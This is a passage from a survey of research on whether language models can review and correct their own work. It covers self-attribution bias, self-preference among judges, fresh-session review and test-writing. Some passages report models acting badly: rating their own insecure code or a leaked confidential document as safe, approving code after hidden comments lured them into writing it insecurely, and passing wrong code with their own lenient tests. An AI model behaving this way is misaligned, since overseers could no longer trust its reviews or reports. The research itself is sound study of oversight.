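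Tsui's two conditions also differed in that a user's message invites a response, whereas nobody had asked the model to check its own half-finished reply. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked for a check every time. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the step word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. They counted how often the model explicitly rejected the step. In ten of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective repetition raised that rate by between 23 and 93 percentage points. In arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the false step when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when the step also appeared as a stored memory.

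Repeating a step also draws attention to it, and Tyen and colleagues had already found that models do much better when told where the mistake is. To separate this effect from that of naming an outside source, Chen, Su and colleagues gave one model versions that marked off the repeated step with brackets or tags but named no outside source. These versions produced part of the increase, and attributing the step to an outside source produced the rest. So part of the model's difficulty was finding the claim to reject.

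Final answers improved much less than explicit rejections did, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step. That may be enough for someone who only wants the answer, but it is less useful in a review, where the author needs to know what was wrong.

### Rating an action after taking it

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code or take an action, such as sending an email, and rate the result for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the model read the work in a user's turn in a new context. In the other two formats, it gave the rating either in the same reply as the work or in its next turn. Across ten models, ratings tended to be more favourable when the conversation implied that the work was the model's own, though not for every model in every setting.

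For code, the researchers could compare the ratings with test results. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated passing from failing code. AUROC is the probability that the reviewer gave a randomly chosen passing piece of code a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

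GPT-5's ratings of its own code had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the next turn, and 0.89 in the same reply. In the same reply, it therefore ranked the failing program above the passing one in about 11 of 100 pairs, compared with one in 100 in a new context. Its ratings of failing code rose more than its ratings of passing code, which brought the two groups closer together.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a fresh reviewer could rank code well and still rate all of it too highly. That may help explain why Kaddour and colleagues found such overconfidence in reviewers that had not seen the conversation behind the code. Their tasks were also different, and an AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a reviewer that only reads the code. We can probably learn more from the drop from 0.99 than from the starting level, which might not hold for other kinds of code.

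Some of the shifts were large enough to change a decision. The researchers hid comments in a code base to lure models into writing insecure code, then asked models whether to approve it. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve the insecure code when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 after it had leaked the document. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

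The bias usually needed both the conversational format and the model's own work. The exception was a set of scenarios about phishing emails and fake virus warnings, in which models also became more lenient about actions that someone else had written for the test. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same two formats, with the code presented as its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own output in some way. Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere, and such a test could show an AUROC of 0.99 for a reviewer that scores 0.89 on its own code in use.

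Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the risk of its code did not consistently reduce its bias. The researchers suggest that having produced something acts as a commitment that biases later judgement, but they have not identified the mechanism. Their tests were short. In a long session, a model might have more reasoning to defend, or the product might have shortened the early part of the conversation.

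### Does telling the model who wrote it matter?

Khullar and colleagues also kept the work in a new context and changed only what the prompt said about its author. A given model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named that model, named another model or said nothing. Telling the model who wrote the work made little difference, so there is less reason to worry that a fresh reviewer will guess the author.

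*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored one another's choices from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the choices came from a fixed list, writing style could not reveal who had made them. Choices labelled "your own selection" scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled "another language model" scored about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten models gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own.

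The two results are closer than they look. A difference of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of the range of a 0-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues call their effect small because they compare it with the much larger effect of the conversation's format. Chae and colleagues had no such comparison, and by scoring repeatedly they could detect a small but consistent shift. There is also no correct set of story elements, so the model had less evidence to weigh against the label than it would when reviewing insecure code. There is still no downside to leaving the author's identity out of a review prompt, particularly when the criteria are matters of taste.

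### Preferring its own answer

In related studies, researchers have a model choose between its own answer and another model's, without labels. Models often choose their own, which researchers call self-preference. Self-preference alone doesn't show bias, because a good model should often prefer its own answer when that answer is better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. They used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answer was right. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, reading each pair in both orders because judges often favour an answer for its position. When only one answer was right and the strongest models chose their own, they were usually correct. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B was right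 in 97% of these choices. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

A model that got a problem wrong may also be bad at recognising the right answer, whoever wrote it, so the 86% may not show the harmful bias that Chen, Wei and colleagues take it to show. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, so that the judge had no answer of its own to favour. On problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong, it gave its own answer a 33% chance of being the better one and another model's wrong answer about 38%, so partiality doesn't explain its misjudgements.

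After this correction, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained across 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some of the larger Qwen models still favoured themselves. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers about 34%, though this comparison rests on only 20 problems. Restricting the comparison to identical wrong answers, in case the other models' errors were more obvious, gave similar results with more uncertainty.

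The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less after writing out a long chain of reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues added their correction, the benefit became inconsistent, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more.

The newer experiment on story elements supports the sceptical view. Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own choices higher scores on average, but the models with the largest gaps had mostly made choices that other judges also liked. Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference after adjusting for this and for each judge's strictness. Their main analysis left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, and including them would have produced a small positive effect. An analysis of all ten judges that let the bias vary between judges found no significant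 effect.

The remaining self-favouring may depend on the criterion. In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of their own coding sessions. Half of the self-favouring came from the score for pleasantness, the most subjective of the five measures. Differences in strictness can also look like favouritism. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three research agents scored one another's papers, and the strictest and most lenient differed by an average of 2.8 points. Kimi Code, the most lenient, did not give its own papers its highest scores.

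Self-preference is therefore a weaker argument for independent review than it first appeared. Most reviews also involve a single piece of work, so a preference between two answers is only indirectly relevant. The larger problem in these experiments is that a judge that gets a question wrong tends to accept wrong answers to it, whoever wrote them. Starting a new conversation doesn't change that.

### Testing a fresh session

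If the bias comes from the conversation, one remedy is to review the work in a different one. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, one function counted Saturdays as working days, and one tutorial used the same key to sign two kinds of security token.

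The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. A program matched its findings to the planted errors by comparing location, wording and type. The results below are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Song calculated F1 for each piece and then averaged the scores.

| Review | What the reviewer read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
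|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the prompt that produced it | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewers in every condition missed most of the planted errors. Even the fresh reviewer found only about 1.4 of the five in each piece, and more than two thirds of its findings didn't match any planted error. Some of those findings may have been real faults that nobody had planted.

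In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but later re-examined the records and withdrew most of that claim. In the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Song could no longer confirm that the descriptions were the model's unedited output, and excluded the run. It scored 19.4%, against 25.7% and 28.6% in the other two, so excluding it raised the same-session review's average.

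Song had also wrongly stated that the conditions ranked in the same order in all three runs. The fresh session came first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%. Its F1 then fell to 25.0% and 23.7% on the same material, a bigger change than any difference between conditions in the table. Song also removed two figures that the first version had misattributed to Tsui.

In the corrected analysis, the fresh session clearly beats only the second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004). Its lead over the fresh session with the request falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.057), and its lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26). If Song had kept the doubtful run, all three comparisons would have been significant. The surviving records don't include the model's raw output, so nobody can fully check the other runs either.

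Even the surviving result has other possible explanations. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the work itself, while the fresh reviews were in English. English may have helped the model reason, but the matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some findings written in English. The second same-session review also had the first one in its context, so it may have left out errors already listed. Song did not track individual errors from one review to the next, so the results don't show how many new errors each kind of second review adds to the first list, which someone choosing between them needs to know.

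The experiment may also have been a poor test of self-attribution bias. The errors were planted, so the conversation that produced the work would not have contained any reasoning that supported them. A model that had reasoned its way to a mistake might gain more from a fresh session. Song also says that every review ran as a separate process with nothing carried over. The same-session reviewer may therefore have read the history as supplied text, not as its own earlier turns, which could have removed much of the effect found in the AUROC experiments.

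The case for a fresh session therefore rests more on Khullar and colleagues, who compared formats directly, than on Song. A fresh session is easy to start, and the evidence gives little reason to think it does worse than the original one. But nobody has yet shown that it reliably finds more errors than asking once in the same conversation, when the errors occur naturally and the work can be checked against a standard.

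### What a fresh reviewer needs to know

A new conversation removes the author's reasoning, but it can also remove information about what the work is for. A fresh reviewer given only the code of CHECKER, the program in IBM's inspection manual, could not find the missing branch for cards of type 46, because only the design document specifies it. Authors who annotate their code for colleagues face the same trade-off.

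Song's results hint that some errors are harder to find without the history. Reviewers with the full history found 18% of the errors that concerned whether the work would function in its intended setting, while the fresh reviewer with only the work found 13%. Song did not test whether the difference was larger than chance. When the fresh reviewer also had the original request but not the rest of the history, the figure fell to 9%. Many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions that a reviewer could find without knowing the request, so the experiment could not show much benefit from supplying it.

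Other evidence suggests that the right context does help. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), one model reviewed changes to Go programs and listed the problems it found, and a second model revised the code using that list. Supplying the surrounding code and similar past changes raised the share of revisions that exactly matched the real one by 3.76 percentage points. When the reviewer reported only one main problem, the same context added 1.16 points. The gains are modest, but they came from facts about the code base, which a reviewer can use without knowing how the author reasoned.

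*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a code review system built by the property company GA technologies. Kleene starts several reviewers without the history of the conversation that produced the code. One works from the source code alone, others can consult outside sources, and another selects and reads relevant rules from a stored collection. The reviewers don't see the author's reasoning, but the system can still draw on other company knowledge. The developer still requests the review and reads the results, so the author keeps control of the process even though the reviewers have a separate context.

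A verdict included in the context can also sway a reviewer. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave reviewing models the full record of an agent's work and tools to inspect the result. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and judged it a failure or a success. Across four models and five sets of tasks, the note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, a reviewer confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been migrated, but still deferred to the expert and failed the work.

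In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the reviewer investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The models were more likely to change their verdicts in reviews where they took more steps, although those cases may just have been harder.

The wording of the note mattered most. In a related test, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a note that a particular kind of error was present influenced it far more than asking it to check for that kind of error. This suggests giving the reviewer the request, the requirements, the surrounding code and questions to investigate. The reviewer should not see the author's explanation of why the work is correct, which pull requests often open with, or an earlier reviewer's verdict until it has reached its own. Brown and colleagues attributed their notes to outside experts, so an author's own assurances might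 carry less weight. But on SWE-bench Verified, the set of tasks closest to ordinary code review, false assurances of success reversed more correct verdicts than false reports of failure did, while the opposite was true on the other four sets.

### Too lenient and too strict

In the olympiad experiment, Gemini rejected 18 of its own 52 correct answers, which Tanveer notes is the reverse of self-preference. But Gemini read each solution in a separate call, as a piece of text to accept or reject, so nothing in the conversation indicated that the solution was its own. The conditions that produce self-attribution bias were therefore largely absent. Gemini's errors also show that a fresh session doesn't guarantee a correct review.

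The reviewing task also affects strictness. Tanveer's shortened solutions may have made some sound arguments look incomplete, though they did not make the other capable reviewer as strict. Asking for more than a verdict can also make a reviewer reject more correct work, even when it did not write that work. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six models short Python and Java programs. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, the share of correct programs that the models rejected rose by 5.4 percentage points.

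Some of those rejections were justified. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the benchmark's labels. With the labels corrected, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. The study Farrag repeated had reported far higher rates, averaging 60.7% for the longer prompt. A high rejection rate shows that a reviewer is too strict only if the work it rejected was correct. Mislabeling is less of a concern for Tanveer's result, since each problem had a single numerical answer.

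A strict reviewer objects on weaker signs of a fault than a lenient one, but it isn't necessarily better at telling good work from bad. A prompt can change how strict a reviewer is without improving that ability. Telling the reviewer to look for faults in the OpenLibrary fix made it rightly suspicious, but the same instruction might have made it suspicious of a correct fix too.

A demanding prompt is therefore only a partial substitute for a fresh session. In the tests on code, when a model rated its own work, the ratings of failing work rose more than those of passing work, so a user can't correct for the inflation just by raising the pass mark, as they could if every rating rose by two points. Once the two groups' ratings overlap, a higher pass mark catches more bad code only by rejecting more good code. Reading the work in a new context separated the ratings again, but it can't supply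 knowledge the model lacks, so errors caused by those gaps will remain.

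## When does self-correction work?

In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues also described three situations in which models do correct themselves: when they receive reliable feedback from outside, when the task makes answers unusually easy to check, and when developers have trained them on a lot of data to correct their mistakes. Newer experiments support all three, but each has limits that matter to anyone designing a review process.

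### New evidence

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows. A repair loop in Lean runs like this:

1. The model reads a theorem and writes a proof.
2. Lean checks the proof. If the proof fails, Lean returns an error message, for example that it doesn't recognise a name.
3. A program puts the failed proof and the error message into a new prompt and asks for a correct, complete proof.
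4. The model writes another proof, and Lean checks it again.

Only Lean's check gives the model new information. The model wrote the failed proof itself, and the request to try again contains no details about what went wrong.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, studied the components of this loop with two small open models. They collected one failed proof by each model for each problem, varied what the next prompt contained, and counted the problems the model then solved within four attempts.

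| What the prompt contained besides the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| … and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| … and notice, failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| … and notice, failed proof, its error message | 40 | 12 |
| … and notice, failed proof, a similar error message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| … and notice, error message only | 41 | 30 |

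Qwen solved 22 more problems when it was given both its failed proof and the resulting error message than when it was given the proof alone. An error message from another problem helped much less, so the content mattered. Most of the useful information was mundane. For 50 of the problems, Qwen had written its proof in Lean 3 syntax, which the current version of Lean rejects. The error message raised the number solved in this group from 8 to 25.

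But Qwen solved 45 problems when it started again from scratch. Seeing the failed proof did harm because the models copied it. Qwen reproduced the old proof in 17% of its new attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 61%. The error message didn't help DeepSeek-Prover at all. Li and Li also ran longer loops of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. Repair with error messages succeeded in 44.5% of Qwen's runs, against 62.8% for fresh attempts. Chance could explain that gap, but not DeepSeek-Prover's, which was 24.5% against 75.3%. Qwen's repair prompts were also about 80 times as long as its prompts for fresh attempts.

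An error message can therefore improve a repair even when repairing is no better than starting over. Other models may do better by repairing than by starting over. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) cites work in which repeated repair was much more efficient than independent attempts.

Tyen and colleagues had earlier found that models could repair a chain of reasoning once they were given the location of the mistake. This fits the same pattern, because the location came from outside the model.

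A user's objection can supply a missing fact too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant errors in answers to 500 hard requests. One error removed the condition from a database command, so it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Models then revised the answers with or without a comment from a simulated user. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it.

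The model that planted the errors also wrote the comments, so the simulated user always knew what was wrong. That model was Gemini 3 Flash, which may be one reason Gemini did so well without comments. When the complaints came from real conversations, Gemini fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while Qwen fixed 53% and 26%. These figures are less reliable because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

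Models also had trouble recognising the benefit of user feedback. In some real conversations, only the revision that used the complaint solved the problem. A judging model that compared Gemini's two revisions from these conversations chose the right one 34% of the time. Measuring the value of user feedback by asking a model which answer is better may therefore wrongly show no benefit.

An objection helps only if it is right. Farrag cites a study by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty.

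### How external checks fail

The usual external check for code is a test, which catches only the faults it was designed to catch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in the tests of SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks based on real software repairs. Some tests never run the code the repair affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that only looks right. Additional tests in *UTBoost* (2025) showed that 92 of 584 repairs (15.7%) that had passed SWE-bench Verified were wrong.

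Coding agents usually choose their own tests, which may give them very little information. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, gave agents 200 SWE-bench tasks and stopped them from running the project's code in some of the trials. Claude Code solved 63% of one set of tasks without running code and 64% with it. Across the two commercial agents, the difference averaged 1.25 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Between 81% and 100% of these agents' failed repairs had passed the agents' own checks. For a weaker open model, only 11% of failed repairs had passed its own checks, so it usually had evidence of a fault but couldn't repair it.

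These tasks may have been poorly suited to showing a benefit. The commercial agents finished more than half of them with a single edit, and Lin and colleagues found that running code helped mainly in particular cases. But the passed checks show that "the agent tested it" can be weak evidence.

One reason is that whoever wrote the code often writes the tests too. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models and had each model write tests for its own programs. The tests caught 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the conversation that had produced the code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone.

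The new conversation was not enough by itself. Tests caught 13 percentage points fewer faults on average when the conversation included both the code and the description than when it included only the description. Writing more tests didn't make up for this, and nearly all the tests ran almost every line of the program. Tests written with the code in view often reached the faulty behaviour, so they probably treated the faulty result as the expected one. *Coding Triangle* (2025) supports this explanation. Models' programs scored up to 40% higher on tests that the models had written entirely themselves than on the real tests. When correct programs supplied the expected results, the gap was at most 5%.

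Myers warned programmers about much the same problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a specification rather than from code. Claude Fable 5's tests failed only 13% of its own wrong programs, but in 44% of cases they didn't pass a correct program written by a person. Some of those tests wouldn't run, and the 13% comes from only seven projects. Even so, the model's tests seem to have passed its own wrong programs more readily than someone else's correct one. GLM-5.2's tests caught 84% of its wrong programs but also rejected the correct one more than half the time.

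A bad test is worse than no test if the model changes working code to satisfy it. In *VIBEPASS* (2026), models' average debugging success fell from 58.6% to 51.8% when they wrote their own tests.

Whether a different model would write better tests is less clear. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied repairs to programs after a library had changed. Tests by the model that made the repair let through 16.1% of the wrong repairs on average, and tests by other models let through 18.7%. The test writer's skill mattered more. GPT-5.6-luna wrote valid tests for 71 of 73 tasks, and Qwen3-8B for only 30. All the models wrote their tests under instructions meant for a writer who hadn't seen the repair. Together with the results of Konstantinou and colleagues, this suggests that keeping the code from the test writer should come before choosing which model writes the tests.

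*ExecCritic* (2026) adds another precaution by generating the tests independently and freezing them. The model repairing the program can then change only the program, so it cannot make a failing test pass by rewriting the test.

Lean avoids most of these problems because it checks the whole proof instead of a few examples. But a model may change a theorem's meaning when translating it from ordinary mathematics into Lean. Lean checks only the translated version, so it could approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *ProofBridge* (2025) therefore adds a second check on whether the two versions mean the same thing, and repairs the translation up to five times if either check fails.

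### When checking is easier than producing

Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished grid takes a minute, because you only need to confirm that the original clues are still there and that each row, column and box contains every digit once. This gap in difficulty between producing and checking an answer is missing, or much smaller, when someone asks which year a treaty was signed. A model that doesn't know the year can't confirm an answer by examining it more closely.

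Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how useful checking was for 37 models on nine sets of problems. Their measure is

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and 75% of the answers a reviewer accepts are right. If the model kept producing new answers until the reviewer accepted one, accuracy would rise by roughly 15 points. Unlike in revision, the model would never have to act on a mistaken criticism.

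Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and smaller for general knowledge and science questions that depend on specialised facts. Multiplying matrices also belonged with the harder tasks to check, since the obvious way to check a product is to work it out again. (A quicker method exists, which multiplies both sides by a random vector, but a reviewer has to know to use it.)

However, models that checked their own answers gained little on any kind of task. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, a model can miss its errors if it finds its own reasoning convincing. Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains were also small because the strongest models had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73%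 of answers by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers by two older model families.

People can often recognise a name that they couldn't recall. Researchers disagree about whether language models have a similar gap between recognising and recalling facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) investigates this and cites an earlier study that found no gap when Qwen-2 answered everyday factual questions.

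Hard mathematics looks more promising. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people marked each step of models' solutions to very difficult problems, and the models then judged their own steps. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had got right. If a model had approved every step, the two shares would have been equal, so it must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

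Some answers are also easier to check because they consist of independent parts. A list of politicians born in Boston can be checked one name at a time, and a mistake about one doesn't affect the others. Kamoi and colleagues count such tasks among the few where prompting alone had worked.

### Training a model to check

Ordinary training examples seldom show anyone finding a mistake, so developers have tried to teach models self-correction directly. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, over two attempts at the same problem. The model gets extra reward for turning a wrong answer right and loses reward for turning a right answer wrong. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), later work in this line showed that reinforcement learning makes self-correction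 usable where imitating sample corrections does not.

To reward good criticism, a developer has to know which faults it should have found. For CriticGPT, also from 2024, OpenAI had people plant bugs in code, so the trainers had a known fault to look for in each critique. But a critic could still learn to please its trainers by raising more complaints. As Farrag notes, the CriticGPT researchers found that longer critiques can contain more invented defects or dwell on trivial ones. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with this by training one model to find faults in written proofs and another, a meta-verifier, to check whether those faults were real.

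Planted bugs and human grading are expensive. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) found a cheaper source of good criticism. A model that can't find the flaw in its own solution often can when it has a correct solution to compare it with. The researchers had Qwen3-8B criticise its solutions while it could see the correct ones, then trained it to give the same criticism without seeing them.

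The trained reviewer and the original Qwen3-8B then worked through up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision. On the hardest science problems, accuracy was 1.5% with no review, 2.1% when the model reviewed itself without the training, and 21.0% with the trained reviewer. On a somewhat easier set, the figures were 11.5%, 11.4% and 42.4%. Without the training, the reviewer's approval rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. Training the reviewer only to say whether an answer was right helped much less, at least in mathematics. A version of the meta-verifier method also had little effect in mathematics, but Wu and Raghunathan had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's own meta-verifier, so this wasn't a full test.

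The size of these gains depends partly on the choice of problems. Wu and Raghunathan used only problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong more than 80% of the time, so the results don't show how much the same reviewer would help a model that is right nine times out of ten.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains models to reason better one step at a time, then trains them to check and correct their steps. These models outperformed those from earlier step-by-step training methods and corrected themselves more often and more effectively.

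### Checking inside the answer

Reasoning models do much of their checking unprompted, before they reply. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models did after first reaching a possible answer, using five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the later checks confirmed the answer the model already had. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The checking took up between 17% and 48% of the text the models produced and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

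*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit for DeepSeek-R1. When the model checked its work after answering, it corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting.

In-answer checking seems to escape the worst failure of prompted self-critique. Accuracy rose for all eight models, so it fixed more answers than it spoiled, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in models of this kind. But its recall is still low, like that of a reviewer who mostly agrees with the author. Kang and colleagues may have missed some of the benefit, because they counted a correction made before the first possible answer as part of reaching that answer. A model that fixes a slip halfway through a calculation has corrected itself, but their figures don't show how often this happens.

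Training on such checks may improve the first answer more than the checks themselves. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on worked solutions that stopped at either the first possible answer or the sixth. Training on the longer solutions raised final accuracy by about four points, nearly all of it from better first answers. Wu and Raghunathan found a similar effect when they trained the author with their reviewer's feedback. On the easier of their two sets of mathematics problems, the accuracy of the author's first attempts rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. If this pattern holds, teaching a model to check its work reduces the need for a later self-review without necessarily making that review more effective.

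### The benchmark that found gains

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for self-correction in general. The researchers released a benchmark called CorrectBench that October and tested a range of methods on about 100 questions from each of seven existing tests. They concluded that self-correction can improve accuracy, especially in complex reasoning, though the effect varied widely by method. The table gives the smallest and largest change from the plain first answer, in percentage points, averaged over several models.

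| Method | What the model does | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RCI | Looks for problems in its answer, then improves it | −5.3 to +5.9 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes questions to check its answer and answers them separately | −1.4 to +18.9 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and rewrites its answer, guided by worked examples | +1.1 to +22.1 |
| Reflexion, no tools | Reflects on a failed attempt and tries again | −18.8 to +0.7 |
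| Reflexion, with tools | The same, with outside information | +2.3 to +8.3 |
| RARR | Searches the web for evidence about its claims | +0.6 to +18.3 |

Two of the benchmark's results agree with the earlier research. RCI, the method closest to the plain review prompts in the negative studies, lowered the seven scores slightly on average. RARR, which brings in evidence, improved all seven.

The larger gains without outside evidence are harder to interpret because the methods didn't start from equal first answers. The plain prompt was little more than a request for an answer in a certain format, while Self-Refine's first prompt in mathematics included nine worked examples. Kamoi and colleagues would call that comparison unfair. In a published example of Reflexion, the model is also told "Answer is CORRECT" when it reaches the right result, feedback a real user could not have given.

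The biggest improvements came on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where the plain first answers averaged 18.6%. GPQA normally offers four choices, so guessing would score 25%. A lower score suggests that something other than a lack of scientific knowledge held the models back, such as the answer format. Even asking models to reason step by step lowered their scores on a coding test by 12.6 points, so the scores were evidently sensitive to the prompt. The main table also has no error bars.

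For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Tie and colleagues published how often Chain-of-Verification repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones, which is enough to calculate break-even points:

| | GPQA | AQUA (algebra) | HotpotQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 31.6% | 36.0% | 52.1% |
| Right answers spoiled | 8.1% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Break-even accuracy | 80% | 82% | 89% |
| Claude's plain first-answer accuracy | 32% | 81% | 88% |

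If these rates apply to Claude's own first answers, the method would add about 19 points on GPQA and almost nothing on the other two tests. On all three, it corrects wrong answers at a much higher rate than it spoils right ones, but on those two Claude's accuracy was already close to the level at which the method stops helping.

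## How much does a second reviewer add if it makes the same mistakes?

Much work has no test or proof checker to settle whether it is right, so people usually ask another reviewer. A second reviewer adds only the defects it catches that the first one missed. That number depends on how good the second reviewer is and how much the two reviewers' mistakes overlap. Two reviewers have correlated errors when they share mistakes more often than chance would produce. Engineers measured such errors in separately written programs in the 1980s, and others have recently measured them in language models. The overlap is large in both, though a second opinion usually still helps.

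### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two reviewers check work that contains 100 defects, and each misses 30. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 30% of the 30 defects the first one left, so nine get past both. The correlation between their misses is then 0. It is 1 if they miss exactly the same defects. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that covers everything in between:

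share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of errors that each reviewer misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each reviewer misses 30% and the correlation is 0.5, both miss the same 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%, of errors.

| Correlation | Missed by both | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
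|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

For equally good reviewers, the last column is (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.5 halves what the second reviewer contributes, whatever the reviewers' miss rate.

Reviewers can also reject correct work. Suppose each rejects 20% of correct answers. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, two unrelated reviewers together reject 36% of the correct ones, while two with a correlation of 0.5 reject 28%. Requiring both to object cuts these figures to 4% and 12%, but recall falls from 70% for one reviewer to 49% for the unrelated pair and 59.5% for the correlated pair. When one objection is enough, independent reviewers find more defects than correlated ones but also raise more false alarms, so someone has to sort through their objections.

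For a panel that votes, a common summary is the effective number of votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

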